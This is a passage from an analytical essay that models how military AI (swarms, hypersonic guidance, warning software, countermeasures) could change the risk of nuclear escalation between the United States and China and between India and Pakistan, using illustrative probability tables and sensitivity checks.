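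The two cases make more sense if confidence in a second strike has two parts. A government may doubt that its weapons will survive, or it may doubt that anyone will be alive and able to order their use. Perimeter addressed the second fear, as did the teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame that planned to let machines launch when a cyberattack threatened their command system. This distinction refines Horowitz's argument, since he says that armed forces afraid of losing their leaders are more likely, at least in theory, to consider full automation.

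The Chinese case has other possible explanations. China may have lacked the technology, or, as Wu infers, its leaders may have thought that even a small chance of retaliation was enough. None of the three dates shows how an insecure state behaves when modern AI is available.

An analysis that relies on one variable misses effects that don't pass through it. For example, if a swarm can find most of a country's launchers, the country is in danger even if everyone's trust in the swarm is perfectly calibrated.

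### A scenario in which systems act together

Campaign analysts model a whole military operation. Such a study can cover days to months of fighting, at least one whole country and many kinds of equipment, according to *Campaign Analysis*, a description from MORS, a professional society for military analysts. *The Case for Campaign Analysis* (Tecott and Halterman, 2021) divides the work into six steps: choosing a question, developing a scenario, building a model, assigning values, testing how sensitive the result is to those values, and presenting the results.

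Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many of a country's 100 mobile launchers would survive a month of conventional war. The scenario specifies who attacks and whether the launchers have already left their bases. The model can again multiply the chance of finding a launcher by the chance of destroying it. Assigning those probabilities is the hard part, because nobody knows them.

Tecott and Halterman recommend giving each uncertain value a range and carrying the uncertainty through to the result, which they call the "input distribution approach". Suppose the chance of finding a launcher is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, and the chance of destroying it anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. The expected number of survivors then averages 58, but it could be anywhere from 19 to 85, with about a one-in-eight chance of being below 40. A government deciding whether to put its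 missiles on alert would care more about that one-in-eight chance than about the average.

They demonstrate the method by repeating and extending Wu's study of China and Barry Posen's 1991 study of NATO's prospects against the Warsaw Pact. Models have an advantage over considered judgment because other analysts can rework them, rather than only agree or disagree.

However, a campaign model's results depend heavily on its scenario. Launchers that have already scattered may survive an attack that would destroy them in their garrisons. The model also estimates only how many launchers survive, so an analyst has to add evidence from history or wargames to learn whether a government with 58 launchers left would wait.

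### A probability model built from expert estimates

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms might lead to war between the United States and Russia. It uses fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and Poisson processes, which treat events as arriving at random at a steady average rate.

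An illustrative version is short. Suppose a warning system picks up 40 ambiguous signals a year, one in 1,000 of them convinces officers that an attack is under way, and one in 50 of those alarms leads to a launch. Then:

40 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.0008 mistaken launches a year

Over 20 years, the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−0.0008 × 20) ≈ 1.6 per cent

Now suppose AI filters out three-quarters of the signals, but officers trust it so much that they are four times as likely to believe the rest. The risk stays the same. An engineer who measured only the number of signals would conclude that AI had greatly reduced the risk, and a psychologist who studied only the officers would conclude that AI had greatly increased it.

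Barrett and colleagues also considered moving missile submarines farther from the other country and lowering alert levels some of the time. Both measures reduced the risk of inadvertent war in their model, but the model doesn't cover their effect on deliberate war.

A Bayesian network, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, can handle more complicated chains. For example, it can represent an alarm as more dangerous during a crisis than in peacetime. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains how to build one for cyberattacks. The modeller combines the experts' opinions on each uncertain quantity into a single probability distribution, then updates it as conditions change. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes these networks as excellent for harms with several interacting causes, but warns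 that experts may overestimate a risk because of a recent, well-known failure.

Suitable experts are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people understand both AI development and a particular area of risk, and that surveying them properly is slow and expensive. Some participants wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for these experts. That seems premature for nuclear questions, because models in Jensen and colleagues' study often changed their answers when asked the same question again.

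An estimate can also change the outcome it is meant to predict. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that fear of nuclear war apparently led the United States to begin a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russia then withdrew its troops from the city, so the encirclement never happened and nobody can check the estimate.

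### The United States and China

Suppose the United States and China fight a month-long conventional war over Taiwan, and an analyst wants to estimate how AI changes the chance that it turns nuclear through inadvertent or accidental escalation. The figures below are illustrative because nobody can measure them, but each one has a reason behind it.

The baseline is the same war fought with the forces of late 2026 but no machine learning. We assume that 20 in 1,000 such wars would turn nuclear. Wu would probably choose a lower number and Johnson a higher one. A reader who prefers 2 in 1,000 can divide all the later entries by ten.

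The baseline includes much that people often blame on AI, such as dual-use missiles like the DF-26 and China's reasons to enlarge and disperse its arsenal, which NSI (2021) described in a paper on emerging technologies and nuclear deterrence. It also includes commercial imaging satellites, since only the software that searches their pictures counts as AI. Fetter and Sankaran report that one company's 21 satellites could photograph a place about six times a day, and that the company planned to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. At that rate, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 32 kilometres between pictures.

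**Swarms** add 2, with a range from −1 to +6. Drones might hunt launchers or attack radars that also warn of nuclear missiles. But China is very large, no large swarm has hunted launchers in a war, and people respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew.

**Hypersonic weapons** add 1, with a range from 0 to +2. This entry covers only the better guidance that AI may bring. Uncertainty over whether a weapon carries a nuclear or conventional warhead would exist without AI. For example, Johnson writes in War on the Rocks that China's DF-ZF glider can carry either.

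**AI in warning** subtracts 2, with a range from −6 to +4. Good software could expose a false alarm or give leaders more time. It could also lead officers to believe a false alarm, which would be more dangerous if China adopted a policy of launching while under attack.

**Countermeasures** subtract another 2, with a range from −4 to 0. They include decoys, jamming and images designed to fool a classifier. They probably help, though a government that hides its missiles well may find it harder to send them orders.

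**Beliefs** get no entry of their own because they affect stability through the other entries, and a separate one would count their effects twice. Chinese leaders who overrate American launcher-finding software may raise their alert level even if the software doesn't work, which is one reason the swarm entry goes as high as 6. American commanders may overrate it too. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2021 Defense One article about an Air Force targeting program with a supposed success rate of 90 per cent and a real one of about 25 per cent.

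**Interactions** add 2, with a range from 0 to +8. Drones that find launchers are more dangerous when missiles can reach the launchers quickly, and even more dangerous if a cyberattack cuts the launchers off from their commanders.

| Change per 1,000 wars | Most favourable | Central | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarms | −1 | +2 | +6 |
| Hypersonic weapons | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| AI in warning | −6 | −2 | +4 |
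| Countermeasures | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Interactions | 0 | +2 | +8 |
| Total change | −11 | +1 | +20 |
| Wars that turn nuclear | 9 | 21 | 40 |

On these figures AI makes the war very slightly more dangerous, but it could also halve the risk or double it.

The extremes are unlikely, because every entry would have to be at the same end of its range. If the entries varied independently, adding the squares of the differences from the central values would give a likely range of roughly 15 to 31. But they aren't fully independent. Better image recognition would find more launchers but also make warning software more reliable, and these effects would partly cancel out. Careless use of AI would make several entries worse at once.

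### India and Pakistan

Most of the entries change when analysts assess a different pair of rivals. The ranges are wider for South Asia because there is less public evidence about military AI there.

The baseline doubles to 40 in 1,000. Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and Lahore, one of its largest cities, lies close to the Indian border.

Swarms add 5 rather than 2, partly because India and Pakistan already used drones against each other in May 2025. Pakistan is also about a twelfth the size of China, so it has fewer places to hide its launchers.

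The hypersonic entry falls to 0 because the two countries are so close that an ordinary ballistic missile arrives within minutes. AI guidance for gliders would therefore make little difference to the time available for a decision.

The score for AI in warning changes from −2 to +2. With so little time, officers would struggle to check the software's output before their leaders had to decide. Horowitz suggests that Pakistan might also be tempted to automate. By the argument about China and Perimeter, that depends on whether its generals worry more about losing their missiles or their chain of command. India has more time to catch a mistake because it usually stores its warheads separately.

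Countermeasures help less. Scattering launchers protects them, but it may look like preparation for an attack, and it gives officers in the field control of the missiles. The interaction entry stays the same only because no public study seems to justify changing it.

| Change per 1,000 wars | Most favourable | Central | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarms | 0 | +5 | +12 |
| Hypersonic weapons | 0 | 0 | +1 |
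| AI in warning | −4 | +2 | +10 |
| Countermeasures | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| Interactions | 0 | +2 | +8 |
| Total change | −8 | +8 | +33 |
| Wars that turn nuclear | 32 | 48 | 73 |

AI now raises the risk by a fifth instead of a twentieth. Even this leaves out China, whose forces influence what India builds.

### Safeguards against a misleading total

An analyst has to score the effects that lower risk as well as those that raise it. An analyst who listed only the dangers in the American and Chinese case would have added 2, 1 and 2, and concluded that AI raises the risk by a quarter.

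Double counting is harder to spot, but one test is to imagine that China's launchers became impossible to find and see which entries shrink. The entries for swarms, hypersonic weapons and interactions would all shrink, because each depends partly on the fear of losing launchers. This overlap is acceptable as long as each entry counts something the others leave out. But if the hypersonic entry already included launchers that drones had found for the missiles, the interaction entry would count them again.

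The baseline also has to stay the same from one entry to the next. If an analyst compared the swarms of 2026 with those of 2020, the difference would include the effects of better batteries and cheaper satellites. Adding that difference to a warning entry that covered only software would produce a total with no clear meaning.

Analysts can test how fragile a verdict is by changing one assumption at a time. For the United States and China, moving any one of four entries to its most favourable value would change the verdict to AI reducing the risk. Only the hypersonic entry is too small to do so. For India and Pakistan, no single change would reverse the verdict, so it is less sensitive to any one assumption, although the evidence behind it is weaker.

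Finally, the analyst should say what finding would reverse the verdict. For the United States and China, a realistic trial in which decoys regularly fooled launcher-finding software could reverse it, since removing the interaction effect would bring the total to −1. Evidence that AI makes war less likely, a possibility the table leaves out, could also reverse it. If better surveillance made a surprise attack on Taiwan harder, and so reduced the chance of war by more than about 5 per cent, that would outweigh the central estimate of the increase in the danger of fighting one. For India and Pakistan, the reduction would have to be about 17 per cent.
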